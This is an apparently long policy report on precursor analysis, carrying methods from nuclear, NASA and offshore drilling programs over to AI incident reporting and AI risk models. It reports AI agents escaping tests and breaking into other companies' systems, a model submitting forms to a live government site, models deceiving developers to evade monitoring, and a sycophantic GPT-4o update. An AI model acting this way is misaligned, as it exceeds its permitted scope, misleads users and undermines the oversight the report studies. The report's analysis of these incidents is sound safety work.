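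The addition had a large effect on the result. Four of the ten leading combinations of failures include the interrupted test, and together they contribute 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. If the analysts had marked the pump as failed, each of the four would have been 50 times as likely, and their sum would have been about 8 × 10⁻⁴, nearly five times the published total. In this case the unextended model left out a way for the crew to recover, so it would have overstated the danger. The assumption about the grid had an even larger effect. The analysts assumed that offsite power took more than three hours to return, as it did in the event. Assuming more than 5.2 hours, by which time the batteries would have run down, gives a CCDP of 2.4 × 10⁻³.

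The Spanish event they analyzed had a much less notable result. A faulty electronic card tripped a reactor, and the steam-driven feedwater pump ran too fast and stopped. The CCDP was 1.22 × 10⁻⁵, only 12 percent above the figure for an ordinary trip. Nearly 80 percent of it came from modeled sequences in which operators fail to control the water level in the steam generators and then mishandle the backup method of cooling. That figure depends mostly on the model's standard assumptions about operators and little on what happened that day.

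### NASA and the Space Shuttle

NASA began adapting the NRC's method in 2007 and changed it considerably. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* (Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues, 2010) treats a mismatch between the models and the observed anomalies as the leading sign of an underappreciated risk, rather than starting from a probability threshold.

NASA's *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* (2011) sets out the process. The table applies the main steps to the foam that broke off the Shuttle's external tank and fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. The right-hand column is a reconstruction, because NASA had no such process at the time.

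| Step | What the team does | Foam strikes, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Build a caseload | Collects reports of anomalies and drops those that meet fixed screening rules | Inspectors find damaged heat protection after a flight |
| Find the mechanism and generalize it | Asks where else the same mechanism could act, and how severely | A bigger piece of foam could hit a more fragile spot |
| Define the failure of concern | Names a specific failure, with a threshold if possible | A hole large enough to let in hot gas during reentry |
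| Gather evidence and grade | Rates how likely the mechanism is to cause that failure, and how likely the failure is to cause a disaster | How often foam would make such a hole, and how often the hole would destroy the orbiter |
| Choose a response | Closes the case, tracks it, or refers it for risk modeling | Refer it for risk modeling |

Generalizing is NASA's main way of addressing the circular scoring described earlier. The team has to imagine worse versions of the anomaly before anyone looks up a probability, so an accident path missing from the model can still get a high grade. Generalizing works only if the team knows the physical mechanism. Maggio, Groen and colleagues describe three trial sessions at Johnson Space Center between 2007 and 2009 in *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*. In some cases, the reports contained too little about the mechanism for the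 team to generalize.

The teams wrote their screening rules as they went along. They could drop a failure if enough redundant equipment remained and the failure had no potential shared cause, no effects elsewhere in the system and no physical effect on nearby hardware. A leak of hydrazine propellant, for example, could damage neighboring parts even if the vehicle could spare the propellant. These exceptions are well chosen, because most of the gaps on Reyes's list were missing connections between pieces of equipment. NASA's rules would probably have kept the 2023 event at Hatch 2, in which one system's electronic card disabled another system.

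Their rules of evidence were even stricter, requiring a team to have at least two types of evidence before grading something "unlikely". The team could cite operating experience only to show that something could happen. Maggio and colleagues explain that citing it to show that something could not happen would "tend to normalize deviance", meaning that people would come to accept a recurring fault because it had done no harm so far. In a few cases, somebody argued that a failure could not be serious because no hazard analysis of it existed. The analysis could equally have been missing because nobody had appreciated the hazard, and NASA changed how the process used such analyses.

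Passing a new scenario to the risk model proved harder. On the last day of the first session, the team searched the Shuttle's PRA for one anomaly it had referred for modeling. The scenario was missing because the modelers had earlier considered it and dropped it as too improbable. The team concluded that someone should reconsider the decision, perhaps in a later block update of the model. It then decided to write a short summary of concern for each such case so the PRA staff could start their own review. NASA later replaced the summaries with a type of functional diagram. This gave the modelers a starting point, but Maggio and colleagues do not describe a deadline for a decision or report that the scenario entered the model.

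None of this came in time for Columbia or for Challenger, which NASA lost in 1986 after a seal failed in a booster rocket. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that seals of the same kind had partly failed on earlier flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable imagery. Under the rule against citing safe flights as proof, NASA would have had to treat those 65 missions as evidence that foam came off, without concluding from them that it was harmless.

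In 1988, a researcher chose the heat-protection tiles as the subject of a risk analysis after astronauts and a NASA safety manager raised concerns about them. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes the work. NASA therefore had access to the idea well before 2003, but it had no routine that forced anyone to act on new anomalies. Its handbook quotes the agency's safety advisory panel as finding that "no process addresses the need to update a hazard analysis when anomalies occur."

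The Shuttle was still flying during the trials, but the second and third sessions reviewed flights that had landed more than a year earlier. Both sessions considered damage to the heat protection. The team referred such anomalies for risk modeling in 2008, but in 2009 it referred some only for tracking, because crews could by then inspect and repair the damage in orbit. Partly for this reason, the share of unscreened anomalies that went to modeling fell from 20 percent to 5 percent. The participants debated how much credit to give a remedy before it has been shown to work, much as the NRC and its critics had in the 1980s. Tracking was a sensible compromise, since it kept recurring faults on record. NASA published the handbook in December 2011, five months after the last Shuttle flight, though the International Space Station program also used the process.

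### A proposal for offshore drilling

The 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico prompted a proposal for a precursor program in offshore drilling, which had no mature risk model. In *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, Cooke, Ross and Stern (2011) compared the disaster to Three Mile Island because each failure that led to it had happened before without catastrophe. They recommended that the US offshore regulator consider a program modeled on the NRC's.

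The regulator would first have needed an outcome to calculate toward. Cooke and colleagues suggested "significant uncontrolled escape of hydrocarbons" as the counterpart of core damage. Next came generic event trees. Their simplest one begins with the failure of a barrier in the well, such as the heavy drilling mud or the cement around the steel casing. It then asks whether pressure tests reveal the problem in time, and whether the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well, seals it if they don't. With made-up figures, if the tests miss bad cement one time in ten and the preventer fails one time in 20, a well with bad cement has a score of:

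0.1 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻³

Operators had 126 blowouts in American waters from 1971 to 2006, none of them close to Deepwater Horizon in severity. Cooke and colleagues noted that 83 of them ended because sediment plugged the well or the gas ran out. A precursor analyst would attribute these endings to luck, although shallow gas pockets, which caused 77 of the blowouts, may behave differently from a deep oil reservoir. Cement problems contributed to 26 percent of blowouts up to 1991 and 46 percent afterwards, and cement was among the barriers that failed at Deepwater Horizon. The increase was a useful warning that someone could have found without an event tree.

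Reporting needed more work. The rules already required operators to report fires, losses of well control and damage to safety systems, but operators kept the results of routine equipment tests until an inspector visited, usually once a year. It was also unclear whether they always logged equipment that they happened to find out of order. Inspectors used those records to issue violations, which discouraged operators from volunteering information. An offshore program could therefore have missed many degraded conditions, which made up most of Reyes's list of unmodeled precursors.

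Cooke and colleagues wanted the regulator to ensure that its reporting system captured every branch of the generic trees, changing the rules if necessary. This would supply the data for scoring events, but it could also steer reports toward failures already in the trees. They did expect analysts to adapt a tree when an event required it. They acknowledged that Deepwater Horizon went well beyond their simplest tree, because the crew failed to divert the escaping gas and oil from the rig, and others later failed to stop the fire, keep the rig afloat and cap the well.

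Scale would also have made an offshore program harder to run. The NRC then oversaw 104 reactors, while the Gulf of Mexico had about 3,400 active platforms. The platforms had less in common than the reactors did, and the offshore industry had little tradition of calculating risk. The nuclear program had started with about five person-years of work a year and was down to about one. Cooke and colleagues thought a small expert group could draw up options for the offshore regulator within six months.

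There is no sign that the regulator adopted the proposal. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over offshore safety later in 2011, agreed with NASA in 2016 to evaluate whether PRA was suitable for the industry. BSEE's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Study* describes a draft guide from 2017 that sets no requirements, and a generic model of a deepwater drilling facility that NASA was still preparing. Morris (2018), presenting the bureau's work, listed a white paper, the guide, the drilling model and a review of data, but no precursor program. The bureau does review incidents daily. Seven years after the proposal, it was still working on the generic model that was supposed to come first.

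### Choices that recur

| Program | Who analyzes | Which model | What happens to a scenario the model lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | The regulator's staff, often using inspectors' results | A model of each plant | The analyst changes the model for that event and can request a permanent change |
| Spain | The regulator and a university | A standard model, with versions planned for each plant | The team adds basic events for the analysis |
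| NASA | Engineers, risk analysts and a facilitator in one room | Grades agreed in discussion, then the vehicle's PRA | The PRA staff receive it and decide |
| Offshore proposal | A team at the regulator, with a review board that includes industry | Generic event trees | The analyst adapts the tree |

Spain's regulator wanted independence from the companies it oversees, whereas NASA wanted people who knew the hardware. NASA's later sessions included engineers who had handled most of the anomalies during the flights. Such people can suggest how a fault might spread, which a coverage check needs most, but they may also be judging events they have already dismissed. A facilitator who accepts only evidence that people can produce on the spot is a reasonable safeguard. It takes a lot of expert time, however. The three sessions covered just over 150 anomalies in total.

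An event can reveal more specific errors in a detailed model than in a generic one, but a generic model can go into use years sooner. An industry starting from nothing would probably have to begin with generic event trees, as the NRC did, and accept that the share of events that fit them is weak evidence of coverage.

Recording new scenarios takes comparatively little effort, but it seems to be the weakest part of all these programs. Each lets analysts extend a model or refer a scenario to the modelers, but none clearly requires anyone to record every mismatch, whatever its score, and the reason for leaving it out of the permanent model. The reason matters because people may later need to reconsider the decision. In the first NASA session, the team could reopen the decision to drop a scenario from the Shuttle's PRA because somebody had kept, or at least remembered, the argument for dropping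 it.

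## Which AI incidents are reported, and to whom

A precursor program for AI would need a steady supply of incident reports, including reports of incidents that caused no harm. American reactor operators must file such reports. AI developers now have some reporting duties too, but most apply only after someone has been hurt or something badly damaged.

### What the laws require

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), only China and the European Union had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. No US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report that an agent has broken out of its test environment, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out.

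| Rule | Main trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Due to start on 2 August 2026, but probably postponed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
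| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour report | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

High-risk systems under the EU AI Act are those with sensitive uses, such as hiring or running infrastructure. The Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one where the system directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The reporting period starts once the provider knows of the incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable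 likelihood of one. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), notes that the provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

Probably no one has to file these reports yet. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Mätzler's December 2026 article, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, lists what took effect that August and does not mention the high-risk rules.

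The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay." A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the code, developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

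Under SB 53, a developer must report deaths or injuries that result from losing control of a model or from unauthorized access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly's analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only one type of incident must be reported even if it causes no harm. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring if the deception shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

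The report can be very short. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the report to state the date, why the incident qualifies, briefly what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It does not require the sequence of events and causes that a licensee event report must include, so an analyst with only the California form could count incidents but could rarely score them.

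New York's law requires the same four items, according to IRMI, and members of the public can also submit reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the New York limit as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If the final law works that way, a company that investigates for a month before making that determination could report later in New York than in California.

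Outside analysts will see little of what AI companies report. California exempts the reports from public records requests. Officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but companies may be able to get supposed trade secrets redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). Confidentiality rules also bind the EU's AI Office. Nuclear plants' licensee event reports, by contrast, are public, so critics of the Oak Ridge study could challenge its scores event by event.

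### Events that caused no harm

Most nuclear precursors caused no injuries and little damage. The entries below show how the AI rules would probably apply to five kinds of event. Some are debatable because regulators have hardly begun to interpret the laws.

| Event | EU rules for general-purpose models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies | Report | Report |
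| Someone steals a model's weights but has not used them | Report, under the code of practice | No report |
| An agent escapes a test and breaks into another company's systems, injuring nobody | Disputed | Probably no report |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring during ordinary work | Probably no report | Report, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| A developer finds that its monitoring was off for a month, and nothing happened | No report | No report |

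The kind of event in the last row matters most for a coverage check. It is the AI equivalent of a degraded condition, which made up most of Reyes's list. None of these laws clearly requires a developer to report such an event.

California's deception trigger comes closest to covering near misses, but it has two limits. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) exclude deception during a test designed to provoke it, which is reasonable because a developer would otherwise have to report its own successful experiments. The more troubling limit is that the developer needs some model of how catastrophic risk arises to decide whether the deception shows that the risk is higher. If the deception matters in a way the model leaves out, it will look unimportant. The NRC's screening criterion based on the licensee's own PRA has the same flaw, but the NRC also has other criteria.

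The third row of the table was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it, because nobody was hurt and there was no serious damage. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

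It is also disputed whether the AI Act covers testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption applies to tests. If they are right, the EU rules would not cover many of the most useful near misses, because developers often learn what a new model can do by testing it. The uncertainty has practical effects. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office still knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

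The AI Office can also ask for information itself. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged those documents insufficient. Such requests are useful for following up an incident, but the office has to know about the incident first.

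### Proposals to report near misses

Pressure to widen the rules grew quickly after the summer of 2026. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

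GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published the same day, is the most relevant proposal. It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The legal protection seems important, since fear of penalties could deter developers from reporting, as it did offshore drilling operators.

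Near misses are hard to define. If the law requires reports of anything that "could have" caused a catastrophe, each developer will decide for itself what could have happened. AI rules could partly avoid this with factual triggers like the NRC's. For example, developers might have to report whenever an agent reaches a system outside its permitted environment, or whenever monitoring fails for longer than a set time. These triggers would produce many reports of trivial events, but a quick first screening could remove most of them, as it does at the NRC.

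The US federal government is moving toward AI incident reporting without a statute. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted forms to a live State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. It is not yet clear which events the process will cover or who will be able to read the reports.

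### No official totals

As of early December 2026, regulators have not published official totals of the incident reports they have received under these laws. New York's law has not taken effect. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymized, aggregated information, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The state's reporting portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, accepts confidential submissions from developers and the public but does not show a running count.

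The first summary may contain very little. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the bar in the state laws, so a total of zero would reflect the definition more than how AI systems behaved in 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and want California to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. The Hugging Face decision suggests that the government does not yet receive enough.

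### Public databases

Anyone can read the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from news reports. In September 2026, its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page featured incident 1697, with news report 7977. These identification numbers may have gaps, so they indicate the database's size only roughly. If the gaps are small, it holds about five news reports per incident.

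Incident 1697 concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a network of license-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing. He pleaded guilty, and the press covered the case. The database is well suited to recording harms like this, which have a victim and a public record. But the system apparently worked as the officer intended, so the case is of little use for learning how AI systems fail.

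Near misses rarely leave such a trail. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), the database and similar projects cover tangible harms from deployed systems, do not track near misses, and pay comparatively little attention to large-scale risks. In the same year, CSET's *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”* described the databases as dependent on citizen reports, volunteers and inconsistent donations. Press coverage probably also favors famous companies and vivid stories, so the databases are a poor guide to how common different kinds of incidents are.

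The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Hazards are events that could plausibly have led to harm, so they can include near misses, but the monitor works from news and can include only those that somebody made public. The OECD has also drawn up a common reporting framework, a standard set of fields for describing an incident. The European Commission wants its reporting guidance for high-risk systems to align with both the monitor and the framework. Shared fields would make it easier to combine reports from different countries, but they would not add events that the underlying reporting rules leave out.

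There is no good estimate of how many incidents these sources miss. Minarick and Kukielka could estimate their own misses by rechecking a sample of the nuclear files, but AI has no complete set of files to recheck. Analysts could instead compare two lists. Suppose one has 200 incidents from a given year, another has 150, and 30 appear in both. If the lists are independent, the second has caught the same share of all incidents as it has of the first list:

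Estimated total = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 would be missing from both. But lists based on the same newspapers overlap more than independent lists would, which makes this estimate too low. The method also cannot count incidents that had no chance of appearing on either list, which include most near misses inside companies.

### Developers' own reports

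Developers are the best source on near misses, because they run the tests and hold the logs. OpenAI has published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Anthropic has published an account of models that reached external systems. Both companies also report periodically on people who misuse their models. Developers' reports can give the step-by-step account of an event that precursor analysts need, which news stories rarely include.

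Each company decides what to publish and when. CalMatters reported in 2025 that only three of 13 companies in one study regularly reported incidents. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses getting timely information to the right people. Sharing among companies could help them fix common faults but still leave outside analysts with nothing to study.

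Developers also miss their own incidents. After the Hugging Face hack, other companies quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). The cracked nozzles at reactors came to light in a similar way around 2001. A sudden cluster of reports may mean only that people have started looking, so the number of published incidents is weak evidence of whether AI systems are becoming more or less safe.

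Some AI systems have no developer who could report an incident. Matias and Zhang are most concerned about models that anyone can download and run. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If somebody released such a worm, the company that trained the model might have no logs of it. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving less advanced models, but does not require them to.

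### The missing denominator

Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of use as well as a complete list of incidents. Nuclear analysts divide by reactor-years, which they know almost exactly because every reactor has a license and a start date. Comparable figures for AI use are mostly private. Suppose reported incidents rise from 20 to 40 a year while the number of tasks agents perform each year rises from one million to four million. The rate has halved, from 20 per million tasks to 10, but someone who saw only the incident counts would think the danger had doubled.

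The available figures count AI agent tools and their users, not the tasks the agents perform. Matias and Zhang report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. Meta's agent system Muse quickly passed four million users after its release that September. The number of tasks can't be inferred from these counts, because some downloaded tools may never be run and one user may start a thousand tasks a day.

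Owners do not always know which AI systems they are using. California's state agencies reported no high-risk automated systems in 2025, but a year later they found that they were using six (Johnson 2026, *California admits using high-risk AI*). A much larger survey of private companies would presumably run into the same problem, and the people running it would have less power to make anyone answer.

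AI uses also vary far more than reactors do. An hour of answering homework questions and an hour of operating a company's payment system do not carry the same risk, so a single total of AI use would be almost meaningless. Analysts would need to count different kinds of use separately, such as tasks in which an agent can reach the internet, run code or spend money.

Minarick had to guess how often nuclear plants had called on their backup feedwater systems, but an AI developer's computers can log every task, along with the tools and permissions the agent had. Developers could publish quarterly task totals by type of permission without revealing anything about individual customers, although the totals would leave out models that people run on their own machines. Without these totals, a single incident can still expose a gap in a risk model, but nobody can use incidents to check the frequencies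 the model predicts.

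## Mapping AI incidents onto AI risk models

To analyze an event at a plant, an NRC analyst opens the plant's SPAR model and looks for each part of the event. No equivalent standard model exists yet for ChatGPT or Claude, so even an analyst with a complete account of an AI incident first has to decide what to compare it with.

An AI risk model sets out the steps by which an AI system's behavior or use could lead to a defined harm, with or without probabilities. Researchers published several in 2025 and 2026. The models differ in what counts as a step and where the steps end, which affects what can be learned about them from an incident.

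### What the models contain

The closest AI counterpart to a reactor PRA is a method for building risk models, described in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). Assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect, and trace a path from each of these to some harm to society. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that assessors also work backward from a harm to the features that could enable it, and that they consider what could go wrong both if the system is incompetent and if it is very capable.

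The numbers are the assessor's judgments, based on whatever tests and other evidence exist. The assessor gives each path a band for likelihood and a band for severity, each of which might span a factor of ten, and records the assumptions behind them. Wisakanto and colleagues chose bands because an AI system has no failure rates like those of a pump or a breaker. Analysts can't divide a neural network into components and test them separately, its developer can change its behavior with a new release, and it may fail in ways that nobody listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modeling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

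Wide bands are reasonable given so little data, but they make a model harder to contradict. An incident rate could be several times higher than the assessor thought and still fall within the band. The framework is also just a set of instructions, so an incident can reveal a missed path only in an assessment that someone has completed with it.

SaferAI, a research organization, and its co-authors have gone further and built nine finished models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, define each one by an attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a leading state's top cyber unit stealing missile designs. The end state is a loss in dollars:

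Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The modelers calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods with 14 broad "tactics", such as gaining initial access and moving to other machines. Each model has a single path, and the attacker must succeed at every step. In a made-up example, 20 groups each attack 50 companies a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success, so the yearly loss is $20 million. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success to 3 percent, the loss rises to $60 million.

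The figures for attacks without AI come from security companies, government agencies and case studies. To estimate what AI adds, experts judged how each factor would change if an AI system could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts did this for the model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight models, the modelers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. Both groups estimated the ransomware model, and the humans expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

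They chose their scenarios partly because these had been common in the past, and they acknowledge that an entirely new kind of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach. The nine models are therefore most likely to leave out the paths that a coverage check is meant to find.

Developers' own threat models usually stop well before the harm. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks that require them to add safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold. The harm a threshold is meant to prevent might be a biological attack, but the company measures whether the model can do certain things. Jackson and colleagues find the thresholds largely qualitative, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for the help a model might give a weapon builder. The numbers come from capability tests, which provide little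 evidence of how likely an attacker is to complete the remaining steps.

Some researchers and companies also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a template for arguing that a model can't enable cyberattacks. The template breaks that claim into scenarios with specific attackers, methods and targets. A safety case isn't meant to cover every risk, but it is easy to check against events. If it includes the claim that a model cannot help with some step of an attack, a single incident can disprove that claim.

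There is no agreed standard for building AI risk models or for mapping incidents onto them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define those methods. If two companies each counted the share of incidents missing from their risk models, the results could differ simply because one company's risk model was more detailed.

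### Why a list of risks can't fail this test

The MIT AI Risk Repository is much larger than any of these models, with 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. But it lists risks by category, with no sequences of steps. An analyst can nearly always find a category for an incident, and finding one doesn't show whether anyone had foreseen how the incident would happen.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of this type in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They collected the risks that developers mention in model cards, the short descriptions published alongside AI models on Hugging Face. They then used GPT-4o to sort these risks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database into the repository's seven categories.

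| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use. That seems right for developers, although their percentages include a lot of copied text. The team counted 37,401 mentions of risk, but fewer than 3,000 distinct risks remained after it removed duplicates. The conclusion is weaker for researchers, because about 160 entries in the repository, or 17 percent, cover malicious use. The percentages show how much attention each topic gets relative to the others, but every description of a well-covered topic could still leave out the same step.

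A match between an incident and a listed risk can mean little, as one of the study's own examples shows. One risk the developers listed is that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces". That entry fits a scam in which criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars, but it would also fit hundreds of other crimes. It leaves out who would make the video, why the victim would believe it and what might stop the payment.

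### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company saw there was a problem, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed, which makes the incident unusually easy to map onto a risk model.

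Before a release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its experts spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers on sensitive topics such as suicide and health. It had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

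These checks show which paths the company was guarding against before a launch, though they are not a risk model. The table reconstructs the path the incident took.

| Step | What happened | What the checks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Training changes interact | Several changes that each looked good weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check | OpenAI tested changes separately, then evaluated the combined model |
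| The model becomes sycophantic | It agreed with users and encouraged them when it should not have | No launch test for sycophancy, though some experts felt the model was slightly off |
| Users try it | The small trial group liked it | The trial measured ratings, preferences and usage |
| The company decides | OpenAI launched because the measurements looked good | Experts' unease did not block a launch |
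| Users come to harm | OpenAI saw risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance, but reported no measured harm | Tests of answers on suicide and health |

In this path, an ordinary user with no bad intentions gets answers they like and is worse off for it. The launch checks did not cover this. People at OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time, the company's published rules for model behavior discouraged it, and research on emotional reliance was under way, but none of this had become part of the launch decision. Similarly, before Three Mile Island, an engineer at B&W understood the danger, but the operators' instructions stayed the same.

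The path also contains a shared cause that an analyst could easily miss. One of the training changes rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and the trial before launch also used thumbs-up ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. That preference probably pushed the model toward flattery, and it also helped the flattering model pass its trial.

Suppose the fixed tests and the trial each miss a behavior problem 20 percent of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss it 4 percent of the time. But if the trial always passes a flattering model, both will miss flattery 20 percent of the time. A reactor analyst would treat this as a common-cause failure. A risk model that listed the two checks as separate barriers would include the right steps but could still underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

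Sorting the incident into a category would have hidden all this. The incident clearly fits under overreliance, which researchers had written about for years, so an analyst using the MIT list would have recorded it as a known risk.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when the measurements look good, and to have volunteers try some models early. The tests fix this particular gap, but letting experts' unease block a launch is probably more valuable because it could also catch the next behavior that nobody has written a test for. However, a company under pressure to ship can always decide that the unease is not serious enough.

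The company also noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A chatbot's risk model can go out of date because people start using the chatbot differently, whereas a reactor's goes out of date mainly when somebody changes the plant. An assessment that covered every important path at launch may therefore miss some a year later.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

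In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

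The published risk model closest to the campaign is SaferAI's model of state espionage, in which an elite unit steals designs from a large defense contractor. The table compares the campaign with the ATT&CK tactics that the nine models draw on. Each model leaves out the tactics its scenario does not need.

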